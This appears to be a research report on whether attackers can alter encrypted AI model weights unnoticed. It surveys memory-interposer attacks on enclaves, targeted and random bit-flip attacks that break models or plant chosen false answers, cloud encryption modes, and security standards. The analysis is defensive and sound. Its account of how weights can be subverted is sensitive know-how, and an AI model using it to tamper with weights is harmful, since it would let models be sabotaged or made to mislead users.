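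The protection that makers promise against software attacks can also fail if the hardware is set up wrongly. In the *Mior* attack, a malicious hypervisor redirected the memory traffic of AMD's security processor, the chip that prepares the ownership table. The chip's start-up checks passed although the table had never been prepared, and the hypervisor could then read and change the memory of protected virtual machines. The attack needed no physical access. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a related report, in which a hypervisor changes a system setting so that the security processor may copy stale data and lose a virtual machine's latest updates.

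### Attackers who can reach the hardware

Wilke (2025), in a doctoral thesis on these environments, explains that access restrictions are meant to keep out other software and memory encryption is meant to prevent physical attacks. Three studies in 2025 (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) tested the encryption against physical attacks using an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

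Only Battering RAM changed what the processor read from memory. The interposer behaved normally at first. It later redirected protected addresses to locations the attacker controlled, "allowing corruption or replay of encrypted memory," according to its makers (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). It worked against the server version of SGX and against SEV-SNP, on machines with DDR4, an older generation of memory. The device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. It also bypassed fixes that Intel and AMD had made after BadRAM, an attack some of the same researchers published in 2024.

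The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks read memory traffic without changing it, so they are evidence about secrecy and don't show that anybody can alter data unnoticed. Underhill (2025), in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, reports that the WireTap researchers extracted cryptographic keys from SGX by watching memory traffic. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the current generation, and to TDX and SEV-SNP. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also have compromised the core of the operating system.

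They still matter for integrity because they share a cause with Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences against such attacks, traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to encryption that always gives the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address under the same key. Someone who can read the encrypted memory can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to data, and someone who can also write to it can replay old ciphertext. The early SGX design for personal computers resisted this class of attack because its encryption changed with every write. *TEE Anchor* concludes that a proper fix would require changing the processor's encryption hardware.

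De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues' *DDRop* (September 2026) showed that replay also works on DDR5. Their interposer drops some writes to memory, so the old data stays in place and the processor later reads it as if it were new. They found that TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX all lack freshness, the guarantee that a read returns the latest data written. On TDX, they used the attack to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestations, the reports meant to assure customers that nobody has interfered. The attack doesn't rely on a software bug in the virtual machine. The attacker does need control of the server as well as the interposer (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

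Replaying old data depends much less on luck than blind corruption does. The old data was once valid, so the attacker can often know or guess how the program will behave when it reads that data again.

### What the makers promise

AMD and Intel responded to the 2025 studies by saying that their products were not designed to resist such attacks. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to Battering RAM, AMD announced no mitigations because the attack falls outside the published threat model, the list of attackers that the product is designed to resist. AMD gave the same answer to TEE.fail a month later in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope.

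AMD had responded differently to BadRAM, an attack that misled the processor about the size of a memory module. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists firmware updates and recommends memory modules that lock the relevant data. One likely reason is that an attacker with the highest software privileges could carry out BadRAM without physical access on machines whose memory modules did not lock that data.

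The makers can fairly say they had disclosed the gap. Intel's white paper on TDX states that it does not defend against replay through physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* adds that an attacker has to install the interposer on the machine, which is harder in a well-guarded data centre. However, many customers buy these products so that they don't have to trust the people who run the data centre. SecurityWeek's report on Battering RAM says the technologies are meant to protect data even from malicious insiders. Physical security does little to stop employees who are allowed in, so a customer who fears the provider's own staff can't rely on memory encryption for integrity.

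### When blind corruption is useful

An attacker who can only scramble data needs certain conditions, and stored weights may not meet all of them. The most important is that almost any error in the target helps the attacker. In the RSA calculation, for example, practically every wrong value of p would work. An attacker who needs one exact value has almost no chance of getting it, because a random 16-byte block has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of taking that value.

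The attacker also has to know where the target is in memory. Encryption makes this harder because he can't search for a familiar value, but the data stays at the same address. Buhren and colleagues predicted the location from the way Linux allocates memory.

Timing mattered in the experiment because GnuPG held the decrypted prime only briefly. The attacker had to corrupt the prime after GnuPG had decrypted it but before the signature was finished. Data that stays in one place for weeks gives an attacker more time.

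An attacker can make up for low accuracy by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 55% chance of hitting the right place and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hit in three is 1 − 0.45³, or about 91%. But each miss may crash the program and prompt an investigation. In TDX's cryptographic mode, a detected change also ends the virtual machine, so the attacker would have to wait for a new one before trying again.

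Finally, the attacker has to learn something from the error, which in the GnuPG experiment required seeing the faulty signature. If GnuPG's default check had been switched on, the program would have stopped with an error message instead of releasing the signature, and the attacker would not have learned the key even after corrupting the right number at the right moment.

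## What does corrupted data do to a model's weights?

The effect of wrong bits in a neural network's weights depends on which bits change and on the number format. One wrong bit can leave a language model unable to answer anything, while another model may work as before with thousands of wrong bits. Errors have a much more uniform effect on RSA keys, where almost any error in a secret prime number exposes the key.

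Most research on damaged weights examines changes to carefully chosen bits in unencrypted memory. It shows how fragile a model can be, but not what an attacker who can't see the weights would achieve. It applies more directly to CTR mode, where an attacker can flip specific bits, than to XTS, where an attacker can only scramble whole blocks.

### Thirteen flips in an image classifier

The best-known early result is from *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), which tested ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's weights, stored as 8-bit integers, took up about 93 million bits. Flipping 13 chosen bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing. Flipping 100 random bits cut it by less than one percentage point.

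The experiments used integer weights because the floating-point version of the model was too easy to break. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single randomly picked weight was enough to make the model useless.

Rakin and colleagues simulated the flips, but they had in mind Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Their attacker has a complete copy of the weights and a small sample of images, but doesn't need the training data. They also tried training the network to tolerate flips, which did not help because some of the 93 million bits always remained vulnerable.

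### Chosen flips in language models

A single flipped bit can ruin a language model, even though language models have hundreds of times as many weights as ResNet-18 and researchers had hoped that this redundancy would protect them. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, and in bfloat16 one flip was enough to ruin each of them. Qwen3-14B fell from 77% to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Guessing would score 25%, so the damaged model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form.

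In these tests, the altered weight stayed within the range of values already in its layer, so a check for absurdly large weights would have missed it. Anyone using the model, however, would have noticed at once that something was wrong.

Guo and colleagues report no physical bit flips, and their results are the best of three runs, measured on 100 questions. Their attacker has full access to the weights, which matters a great deal because they found only 40 bits, out of roughly 237 billion in Qwen3-14B, that could each push the model's MMLU score below chance. They evaluated only a small set of candidates, so there may be many more. But if there were only 40, a random flip would hit one of them about once in six billion tries. They also cite an earlier experiment by Almalky and colleagues in which a small Qwen model still had 94% accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive after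 500 sign-bit flips.

A model that scores 0% won't stay in service for long. The same researchers later looked for damage that users would be less likely to notice. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) used between 3 and 14 bit flips, depending on the model and number format, to make three language models give chosen false answers to two questions, about the first US president and the world's highest mountain. After four flips, the 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B still scored 81% on school mathematics and 76% on reading comprehension. Llama-3.1-8B was damaged more, scoring 65% and 56% after 13 flips.

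Two trivia questions are a narrow test, and they don't show that an attacker could change any behaviour he likes this way. The attacker in *TFL* again knows all the weights and also has access to the machine running the model. Guo and colleagues describe using Rowhammer on a computer with DDR3 memory, which is two generations old, but don't give separate results for physical bit flips.

Damage can also make a model more expensive to run while leaving its answers mostly right. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each word. After six bit flips, Mixtral-8x7B wrote answers about three times as long when it sorted news stories by topic, but its accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 83.8% before. An operator who watched only accuracy would not have noticed the change. The same flips did hurt Mixtral's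 summaries, whose score on a standard measure of overlap with human-written ones fell from 0.36 to 0.10.

Lin, Zheng and colleagues also assume full knowledge of the weights, an assumption they consider realistic because many such models are public. They say they did not flip the bits on a live system.

The assumption that an attacker has a complete copy of the model is much stronger when the developer keeps its weights secret, because such an attacker has already defeated the encryption's main purpose. The attacker would also have to find the right place in memory and change one bit there without changing the bits around it.

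### Flips at random

Random flips say more about a blind attacker, and in bfloat16 they do a lot of damage. The reason lies in the format. Take the weight 0.15625, with its exponent field of 124. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.15625. Flipping the top fraction bit gives 0.21875, and no flip of a single fraction bit can change a weight by more than half its size. Exponent bits behave differently. If p is the position of the bit, counted from 0 at the low end, a flip changes the weight x to

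x′ = x × 2^(±2^p)

with a plus sign if the bit goes from 0 to 1. The lowest exponent bit doubles or halves the weight. The highest, with p = 7, multiplies 0.15625 by 2¹²⁸ and gives about 5 × 10³⁷. Practically all trained weights are smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0 and a flip makes them enormous.

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) simulated random bit flips in the bfloat16 weights and intermediate results of Llama-3.1-8B. An error rate of one bit in ten billion was enough to lower the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test. At one in a billion, accuracy fell to the level of guessing in all 100 runs.

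The model has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, so even an error rate of one in ten billion flips about 13 bits, and one in a billion flips about 128. Each flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting a weight's top exponent bit. With 13 flips, there is a 57% chance that at least one does, and with 128 it is practically certain. Flips in the top exponent bit alone could explain most of the result.

Ko and colleagues conclude that language models can be significantly more fragile than image classifiers, because they lose accuracy at error rates two or three orders of magnitude lower. This comparison is partly misleading because the classifier they tested, ResNet-50, has only about 25 million weights, so the same error rate gives it about 300 times fewer wrong bits. ResNet-50 mostly collapsed at an error rate of one in ten million, which is about 40 flipped bits. The two kinds of network don't look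 very different when compared by the number of flipped bits.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) ranks number formats by how well language models recover from flipped bits: quantized integers first, then the 16-bit format float16, then ordinary 32-bit numbers, and bfloat16 last. These tests flipped bits during computation, not in stored weights, but the same explanation applies. Bfloat16 uses half its bits for the exponent, whereas float16 has only five exponent bits and can't represent numbers as large.

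### A scrambled block of bfloat16 weights

In XTS, one altered block randomises eight bfloat16 weights, and each has an even chance of ending up with a magnitude of 2 or more, or not finite. All eight stay below 2 with probability

(1/2)⁸ = 1/256.

In 255 out of 256 cases, at least one weight is larger than almost anything that training produces, and on average four weights are.

Most of these weights are not just slightly too large. A random exponent field is equally likely to hold any of its 256 values, so sizes spread evenly across the powers of two. The chance that a weight reaches 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) or is not finite is 65/256, or 25%. For the block as a whole, the chance that at least one weight does so is

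1 − (191/256)⁸ ≈ 90%.

About 3% of scrambled blocks contain an infinity or a "not a number" value, which tends to spread through every later calculation that uses it.

A network multiplies each weight by an input and adds up thousands of these products, so a weight of that size dominates the sum. If the weight is 10¹⁹ and its input is 0.1, the product is 10¹⁸ and the other products no longer matter. Ko and colleagues explain that the error may persist because language models carry each layer's result forward to later layers, and because their attention mechanism, which combines information from different words, can spread one faulty value to many of them.

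The 1 in 256 scrambled blocks whose eight weights all fall below 2 in magnitude are probably harmless. About 84% of random weights below 2 are also smaller than a millionth, so the effect is much like setting most of the block's weights to zero, which usually matters little in a model with billions of weights. Only about 8% of all random bfloat16 patterns fall between a millionth and 2, where ordinary weights lie, so an attacker who scrambles a block will almost never get eight plausible but wrong weights.

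### A scrambled block of 8-bit integers

The same block holds sixteen 8-bit weights, and corruption can change each one by only a limited amount. Every random byte is an integer from −128 to 127, so with the scale of 0.002 from the earlier example, the recovered weight must lie between −0.256 and 0.254. The weight 0.15625, stored as 78, would change by 0.18 on average and by 0.41 at most.

In the scheme that Rakin and colleagues used, the scale depends on the largest weight in the layer, so a random byte can't produce a weight noticeably larger than that one. The limit applies to blocks that contain only integer weights.

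Scrambling a block flips about 64 of its 128 bits. That is fewer than the 100 random flips that lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than one percentage point, though those flips were spread over the whole network rather than concentrated in one block. A language model has far more weights than ResNet-18, so scrambling one block of integer weights will probably make no measurable difference.

Storing weights as integers probably makes severe damage rare, but it doesn't rule it out. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 simulations on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit integer weights, in which about one bit in 3,300 was wrong. That error rate is 300,000 times higher than the one that reduced every run of Llama-3.1-8B to guessing in bfloat16. Most runs stayed close to normal, but 26 of them (5.2%) left the model badly broken, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts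 text) above 100. The worst reached 6,442. In some cases, flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the damage.

### Repairing whole weights

Few researchers have studied the errors that corrupted ciphertext produces in decrypted weights. Ponader and colleagues studied them in 2020 with MILR, a program that repairs whole weights, and often whole layers, in damaged networks.

MILR works because each layer turns an input into an output by known arithmetic. If MILR has a correct input and output for a layer, it can often solve for that layer's weights, much as one solves simultaneous equations.

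The researchers simulated errors in three small image classifiers with 32-bit weights. One recognised handwritten digits and had about 1.7 million weights. Without repair, it kept at least 97.3% of its normal accuracy as long as no more than one weight in two million was wrong, an average of less than one wrong weight in the whole network. With MILR repairing the weights, it kept 99.9% even when one weight in 2,000 was wrong, or more than 800 in total. In a smaller network for colour photographs, the repair began to fall short when more than one weight in 10,000 was wrong, or about 70 in total.

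They also replaced entire layers of the digit network with random values. Accuracy fell to about 10% when they randomised either of its two dense layers, in which every input connects to every output. Randomising the small sets of constants that these layers add to their results had no effect on accuracy. MILR restored every layer except two, for which it had too few equations.

The whole-weight test understates the damage that tampering would do in encrypted memory, because it flips every bit of a weight, whereas decrypting altered ciphertext gives random bits. Flipping every bit turns an exponent field of 124 into 131, so 0.15625 becomes about −28, which is a large error but far smaller than 10¹⁹. The test also picks the damaged weights independently, while one altered XTS block would corrupt four neighbouring 32-bit weights together.

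The repair data is also bulky, taking up 6.81 MB for the digit network, slightly more than the 6.68 MB of a complete spare copy of the weights. As Ponader and colleagues point out, a spare copy can't detect errors by itself, but a spare copy and a hash would let the developer detect and repair them in about the same space, if the developer keeps both somewhere safe.

MILR's error check detects only errors that meaningfully change a layer's output. In tests with randomly flipped bits, it missed at least one damaged layer in about a fifth of the runs on the digit network, although accuracy in those runs still recovered to 99.9% of normal. This is reasonable for a program that has to keep a network working after accidents, but it is not a security check, because a developer who wants to know whether somebody has altered the weights needs to detect harmless changes too.

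### Encrypted weights on NVIDIA's Jetson boards

Some products already keep model weights in memory of this kind. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin and Jetson Thor are small computers that run models inside robots and other machines. Both encrypt their memory with 128-bit AES-XTS by default to protect it from hardware snooping, according to *Memory Encryption*, a page of NVIDIA's developer guide. The page mentions no integrity check, and *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the encryption doesn't provide one.

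As the XTS formula predicts, Horvath and colleagues found on real hardware that faults in the encrypted data corrupted at least 16 bytes at a time, often aligned with the 16-byte blocks, and that single flipped bits were no longer visible. They add that randomly corrupted bfloat16 weights are likely to "blow up". They also found that memory faults on these boards can change a small model's behaviour while it keeps running, so a model that still answers may have corrupted weights.

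### What an operator would notice

Scrambled bfloat16 weights are the easiest damage to spot because real weights use few exponents. *ZipServ* (2026) and *LCT* (2026) confirm that at most 11 exponents cover more than 95% of the weights in real language models, as the bell curve predicts. According to *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025), only about 40 exponents occur in the main weight matrices of recent models.

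A server could therefore reject only blocks with an exponent that the original model never uses, which is a looser test than allowing only the seven most common exponents. Genuine blocks would always pass, and a random block would pass with probability (40/256)⁸, or about once in 2.8 million tries. Even without such a test, the operator would often notice the corruption from garbled answers. Extreme values can also stop the program with an error, so Guo and colleagues kept their altered weights within the normal range.

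Much other damage has no measurable effect. *LM-Fix* (2025) describes a program that looks for flipped bits in running language models. The few flips the program missed were mostly in the least significant bits, and the paper reports that they caused no meaningful change in perplexity. Scrambling a block of integer weights will often have no measurable effect either. Banerjee and Aarne's expectation that crude tampering shows up quickly therefore fits bfloat16 models better than quantized ones.

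The most worrying changes do harm without being noticed. The clearest examples are the false answers in *TFL* and the long-winded Mixtral, but in both cases the researchers knew every weight and could choose each bit. An attacker who can only scramble XTS blocks has neither advantage. He might still get such a result by luck, most plausibly in a quantized model, where each attempt does limited damage and is less likely to be noticed. But he would need to see how the model's answers had changed to know which attempts had worked.

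## How are an AI developer's stored weights encrypted?

The large cloud providers encrypt everything their customers store and publish the encryption mode for many services. Amazon's object storage uses an authenticated mode that rejects altered data, but its block volumes use XTS, which does not. AI developers have published far less about how they encrypt their own weights. The security guidance for them gives specific advice on secrecy but is much vaguer about how to detect changes to stored files.

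A weights file can be encrypted in several layers. The developer's software may encrypt it before upload, the storage service encrypts whatever it receives, and the drive may encrypt the result again. Each layer has its own key and can use its own encryption mode.

An integrity check at one layer detects changes made below it. Suppose a drive uses XTS and the storage service above it uses AES-GCM. If somebody alters the ciphertext on the drive, the drive decrypts it to noise and reports no error, but the service's tag check then fails and the service doesn't return the file. If only the drive encrypts the data, no cryptographic check catches the change.

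### "AES-256" is a key length

Descriptions of encrypted storage often name only AES-256. The 256 is the key length in bits, so an attacker guessing the key would face 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. But an attacker can alter ciphertext without the key, and whether decryption then reports an error depends on the encryption mode, which the name AES-256 doesn't specify.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses the label "AES-256" for two encryption modes that treat altered data in opposite ways. *How Amazon EBS encryption works* describes the encryption of block volumes as "industry-standard AES-256", and AWS's overview of encryption in S3, its object storage, also gives AES-256. Only AWS's more technical documentation adds that the volumes use XTS and S3 uses GCM. When a customer's program requests S3's standard encryption, it also specifies only the value "AES256".

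### Drives and block volumes

Drive encryption mainly protects data on hardware that leaves the data centre. In Microsoft's example, staff mishandle a hard drive during maintenance, and an attacker takes it and connects it to another computer. The attacker wants to read the data and doesn't plan to put the drive back, so an encryption mode without an integrity check is enough to stop him.

AWS uses XTS with a 256-bit key for the fast drives inside its servers. A hardware module encrypts the data, with separate keys for each customer and volume. Google encrypts its hard disks and solid-state drives with AES-256, apart from a few older disks that use AES-128. Google doesn't name the mode for these drives in its May 2024 description of Google Cloud's default encryption.

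Amazon's Elastic Block Store (EBS) provides block volumes, which are virtual disks that a server uses over a network. According to AWS's *Putting the pieces together*, a special card in the server encrypts every block in XTS mode before the data goes to the machines that store it. The card receives the volume's key from AWS's key service and keeps the unencrypted key only in temporary memory, for as long as the volume is in use.

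The storage machines therefore handle only ciphertext, which helps keep the data secret, but XTS would not reveal a change to that ciphertext. AWS's description mentions no separate authentication tag for the blocks, although EBS may have internal checks that the description leaves out. Customers can also use a file system that does its own encryption, but this would help against tampering only if the file system authenticates the data.

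In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker says that AI companies' researchers sometimes also keep weights outside data centres, on their own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become less common. On a Windows laptop that uses BitLocker, these files would be encrypted with XTS by default.

### Object storage

Object storage holds whole files, called objects, in containers that most providers call buckets. Unlike a disk sector, an object has room for an authentication tag.

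Amazon S3 has automatically encrypted every new upload since January 5, 2023. It encrypts each object with its own key using AES-GCM, according to AWS's *Using server-side encryption with Amazon S3 managed keys (SSE-S3)*. If somebody altered the stored ciphertext, AES-GCM's authentication tag would no longer match when S3 read the object. The encryption covers an object's contents but not its metadata (descriptive labels), so it wouldn't protect a model's hash that a developer stored there.

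Google Cloud splits stored data into chunks of up to several gigabytes and encrypts each with its own key. When it reads a chunk, it decrypts the data and checks its integrity. Google prefers GCM mode, but where it uses CBC or CTR, it can add HMAC-SHA256, a hash-based MAC. Google's block volumes follow the same general design, so Google appears to authenticate data there too, while AWS describes only XTS for its volumes.

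Google also gives a chunk a new key whenever its contents change, which limits the harm if a key leaks. This alone doesn't stop someone from replaying an old chunk with its old key.

Customers can find it hard to learn which mode protects a particular file. In *What encryption is used for storage?*, PhilippeB noticed that Google's documentation promised GCM only "in most cases" and asked on Google's forum how to confirm that a given data centre didn't use CBC. PhilippeB was told that Google prefers GCM but still supports CBC and CTR. Asking whether Google always adds a MAC to those two modes would have been more useful for judging integrity, because CBC with a properly applied MAC also detects changes.

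Microsoft is less specific about its Azure cloud. Its *Explore Azure Storage security features* describes the encryption as 256-bit AES and compares it to BitLocker, but the comparison is too loose to show that Azure also uses XTS. Neither this document nor Microsoft's overview of Azure encryption names a mode, though Microsoft may do so elsewhere.

### Who can still replace the file

The tag in S3 doesn't stop someone with permission to write to the bucket from replacing the model. Suppose an attacker takes over an employee's account and uploads a changed model under the old name. S3 encrypts the new file, computes a new tag and later returns the file without an error. The tag shows that nobody has altered the file since S3 received it, but not that the developer approved the upload.

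Authentication inside the storage service therefore helps against someone who can reach the disks or storage machines but doesn't have the keys. It doesn't help against someone with stolen login details, who can upload readable weights whatever the encryption mode. That attacker is in a much stronger position than someone corrupting encrypted memory, because he chooses every number in the weights.

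### Encryption before upload

A developer can narrow this gap by encrypting and tagging the file before upload, using a key that the storage service never has. Someone who can write to the bucket but lacks the key can still delete the file, replace it with one that fails the check, or put back an older file that the developer made.

AWS and Microsoft both supply software that can encrypt stored weights. AWS's *Supported encryption algorithms* lists AES-GCM as the default in version 3 of the S3 Encryption Client, which appends an authentication tag to the encrypted object. By default, versions 1 and 2 let a program decrypt GCM data while it was still arriving. The tag depends on the whole message, so the software can't check it until the last byte has arrived. A server that loaded a model this way would have to wait for the check before using any of the weights.

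GCM also limits each encryption to about 2³² blocks of 16 bytes, or 68.7 GB, because it numbers the blocks with a 32-bit counter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 805 GB file would need at least twelve separate encryptions, each with its own tag, and the developer would need some way to show that the pieces belong together.

Microsoft's encryption software for Azure Storage shows what can go wrong without a tag. Version 1 used CBC, which works on whole 16-byte blocks, so the software padded the data to fill the last block and checked the padding after decryption. In a *padding oracle* attack, an attacker repeatedly submits altered ciphertext and gradually works out the plaintext from whether decryption fails. According to ManuYareshimi (2022), in *Azure Storage updating client-side encryption in SDK to address security vulnerability*, an attacker who could write to the stored file and see the failures would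 need 128 attempts per byte.

Google reported the flaw, and Microsoft released version 2, which uses GCM, on July 12, 2022. Microsoft's *Mitigation for Azure Storage SDK Client-Side Encryption Padding Oracle Vulnerability* (2022) states that the company knew of no exploitation affecting Azure services. Reading an 805 GB model by exploiting the flaw would have taken about 100 trillion attempts, so large weight files were probably safe. Smaller files were at risk of being read as well as altered, because the encryption had no integrity check.

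Researchers have also built encryption into the model file. *CryptoTensors* (2025) extends the safetensors format and encrypts each weight matrix with its own key. The header stays readable, but a digital signature protects it. The signature protects the weights too only if it is tied to them, for example by including an authentication tag for each matrix in the signed header.

Even when the weights are encrypted before upload, every server that decrypts the model needs the key. With GCM, anyone who has that key can also produce a valid tag for a changed file, so an attacker who breaks into one server could forge a model that all the others accept. A digital signature avoids this because the servers need only the public key to verify it.

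The table sets out the documented modes. The last column is about the encryption alone, since a service may run other checks as well.

| Layer | Service | Encryption as described | Does it reject altered data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Amazon's local server drives | AES-256 in XTS | No |
| Drive | Google's disks and solid-state drives | AES-256 | Unclear |
| Block volume | Amazon EBS | AES-256 in XTS | No |
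| Object storage | Amazon S3 | AES-256 in GCM | Yes |
| Storage systems above the drives | Google's cloud | AES-256, preferably in GCM | Yes |
| Object storage | Azure Storage | AES-256 | Unclear |
| Before upload | S3 Encryption Client, version 3 | AES in GCM | Yes |
| Before upload | Azure client software, version 1 | AES in CBC | No |
| Before upload | Azure client software, version 2 | AES in GCM | Yes |

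### What developers have published

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, advises developers to encrypt weights in databases, file systems and backups with a strong standard, "e.g., AES-256", and to use TLS 1.2 or later when they send data over a network. This advice, in the Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, draws on what its members have published and on discussions with their security experts.

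TLS detects changes made in transit, so this advice covers integrity on the network but not on disk. The Forum also recommends backups so that developers can recover from tampering, but these only help if developers notice the tampering, ideally before the altered file has replaced the good one in the backups.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now publishing as Irregular), describes a reference design for running a model inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The encrypted weights are kept in ordinary cloud storage. To start the model, a loader program in the enclave uses attestation to prove its identity to a key service, obtains the key and decrypts the weights.

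Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may control everything outside the enclave, including the storage buckets. They argue that encrypted weights can still be stored there, under weaker security than the enclave's, because nobody can read them without the key. The argument is sound for secrecy, but it holds for integrity only if the loader rejects altered weights, and their design specifies only "strong encryption". The risk they list for stored weights is theft by someone who hopes to decrypt them later.

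The paper mentions AES-GCM as an example of the algorithms such systems use. A loader that used GCM for the weights would detect tampering with the stored file. But the paper's wording would also fit a loader that used CTR without a MAC, which would not detect tampering.

Two of the paper's other warnings are relevant to integrity. First, a bug in the code that reads in the parameters could let an attacker take over the enclave. A loader that checked a tag first would keep altered files away from that code. Second, an attacker might roll back the enclave software to a retired version with a known flaw, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise operators to withdraw that version's access to the key. They give no similar advice about retired weights.

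Neither the Forum nor this paper discloses which mode or tag a named developer uses for its own weights. The paper describes a design that others could follow, not how Anthropic stores its Claude models. According to the cloud documentation, weights in S3 would be encrypted with GCM and weights on an EBS volume with XTS, unless the developer adds its own encryption. The documentation doesn't show where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta keeps its weights, or what the developer's own software does to them first.

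### What the security standards ask for

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand theft by attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a developer at these levels should encrypt the weights with a key generated and stored inside an enclave, protect the enclave against physical attack, and run only audited and signed code in it. The signing requirement protects the integrity of the code but does not cover the weights.

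The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, is turning the top security level into a detailed standard. Its aims include protection from manipulation as well as theft, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as version 0.1 in March, lists confidentiality, integrity and availability as the objectives for weights and other critical assets.

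Thiergart and colleagues explicitly call for cryptography that both hides data and detects changes to it whenever it travels between accelerators or between buildings. They also want accelerators to accept only signed code and to keep their keys in a dedicated hardware store. For other uses of cryptography, they defer to existing government frameworks and each organisation's own policies.

This division is reasonable for a first draft, which concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. A developer could start adding tags to its model files much sooner. But one of the draft's most distinctive measures works only against theft. The draft keeps weights in isolated networks called Weight Enclaves, where hardware caps the rate at which data can leave. If the cap were one megabyte per second (a figure chosen only for illustration), an 805 GB model would take more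 than nine days to copy out. The cap would not prevent someone from altering 16 bytes of the model, because that requires no outgoing copy.

Transfers too large for the cap must travel between sites on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues require "appropriate physical safeguards" for these but don't specify an encryption mode in that rule. An authentication tag or signature would be especially useful because the disks leave the building, and the receiving site could check the data before loading it.

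RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) treats manipulation as a threat alongside theft. It proposes purpose-built data centres at SL5 that protect the confidentiality and integrity of weights. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through mathematically verified protocols. It also uses *data diodes*, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

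These measures leave fewer places from which anyone could reach the weights, but they don't replace an integrity check on the file itself. They also involve limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which leaves most commercial models in ordinary data centres.

NIST is preparing broader security controls for AI systems that cover model weights. The stated aims include integrity, confidentiality and availability.

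## Which attackers could alter stored weights unnoticed?

Someone who can write to encrypted storage can corrupt a weight file more easily than researchers corrupted GnuPG's memory, but has much less to gain. Random damage to weights usually either breaks the model visibly or does nothing useful to the attacker. Attackers who put back an old model or publish one of their own have the most to gain, and a MAC alone doesn't reliably stop either.

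### A weight file compared with a running program

The GnuPG attack worked only because six conditions held at once. The table compares them with the conditions for a weight file on a disk that uses XTS without an authentication tag.

| Condition | Secret in a running program's memory | Weight file in storage | Whom does the difference favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access without the key | Needs a device on the right machine, or control of its hypervisor | Possible wherever a copy lies | Attacker |
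| Knowledge of location | Changes with each run | Stays the same | Attacker |
| Timing | The secret is in use only briefly | Any time before the next load | Attacker |
| Repeated tries | One for each run of the program | One for each load of the file | Usually the defender |
| Visible result | The program releases the faulty output | Depends on who can query the model | Depends on the service |
| Any error helps | Yes, for an RSA prime | No | Defender |

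Developers copy weight files to long-term storage, backups and many servers, which gives an attacker more places to alter them. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, warns that compromising any one component of the hardware behind an AI system could let an attacker change its weights. How much control the attacker gets depends on which component is compromised, and altering a backup has no effect if no server ever loads it.

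The location of a change matters less in a weight file. An RSA prime of standard size takes up 128 bytes, and Buhren and colleagues had to find it in a laptop's 4 GB of memory. A weight file consists almost entirely of weights, so a change almost anywhere in it would damage some of them. To find a particular weight, an attacker would need to know the model's architecture and file format, but the weight would stay in the same place for as long as the file existed.

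The attacker also doesn't have to hurry, because an altered file produces the same fault every time a server loads it, whereas a corrupted value in memory disappears when the program restarts. This persistence helps the attacker as long as nobody notices the fault, but once somebody does, engineers can investigate it more easily because they can reproduce it.

Repeated tries are slower with a file because a change takes effect only when a server next loads the file. If a server loaded it once a day, 1,000 tries would take almost three years. The attacker could alter many blocks at once, but in bfloat16 the damage would soon become obvious.

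Whether the attacker can see the result depends on how the developer uses the model. Anyone can send prompts to a public chatbot, but few outsiders can send them to a model that a company uses only for internal research. If the attacker altered the file before the developer tested it, the developer might cancel the release because of the test results.

The biggest difference is that a random error in the weights reveals no secret. Ko and colleagues found that errors in sign and fraction bits didn't significantly affect accuracy until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong. Errors in exponent bits made accuracy collapse at rates ten million times lower. Neither outcome lets an attacker control what the model does.

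Some attackers may only want to break the model. Banerjee and Aarne call this *model sabotage*, as opposed to *model subversion*, which makes the model serve the attacker's interests. A saboteur who can overwrite parts of a file can usually destroy all of it, so blind corruption offers little extra, except that it might be mistaken for a hardware fault.

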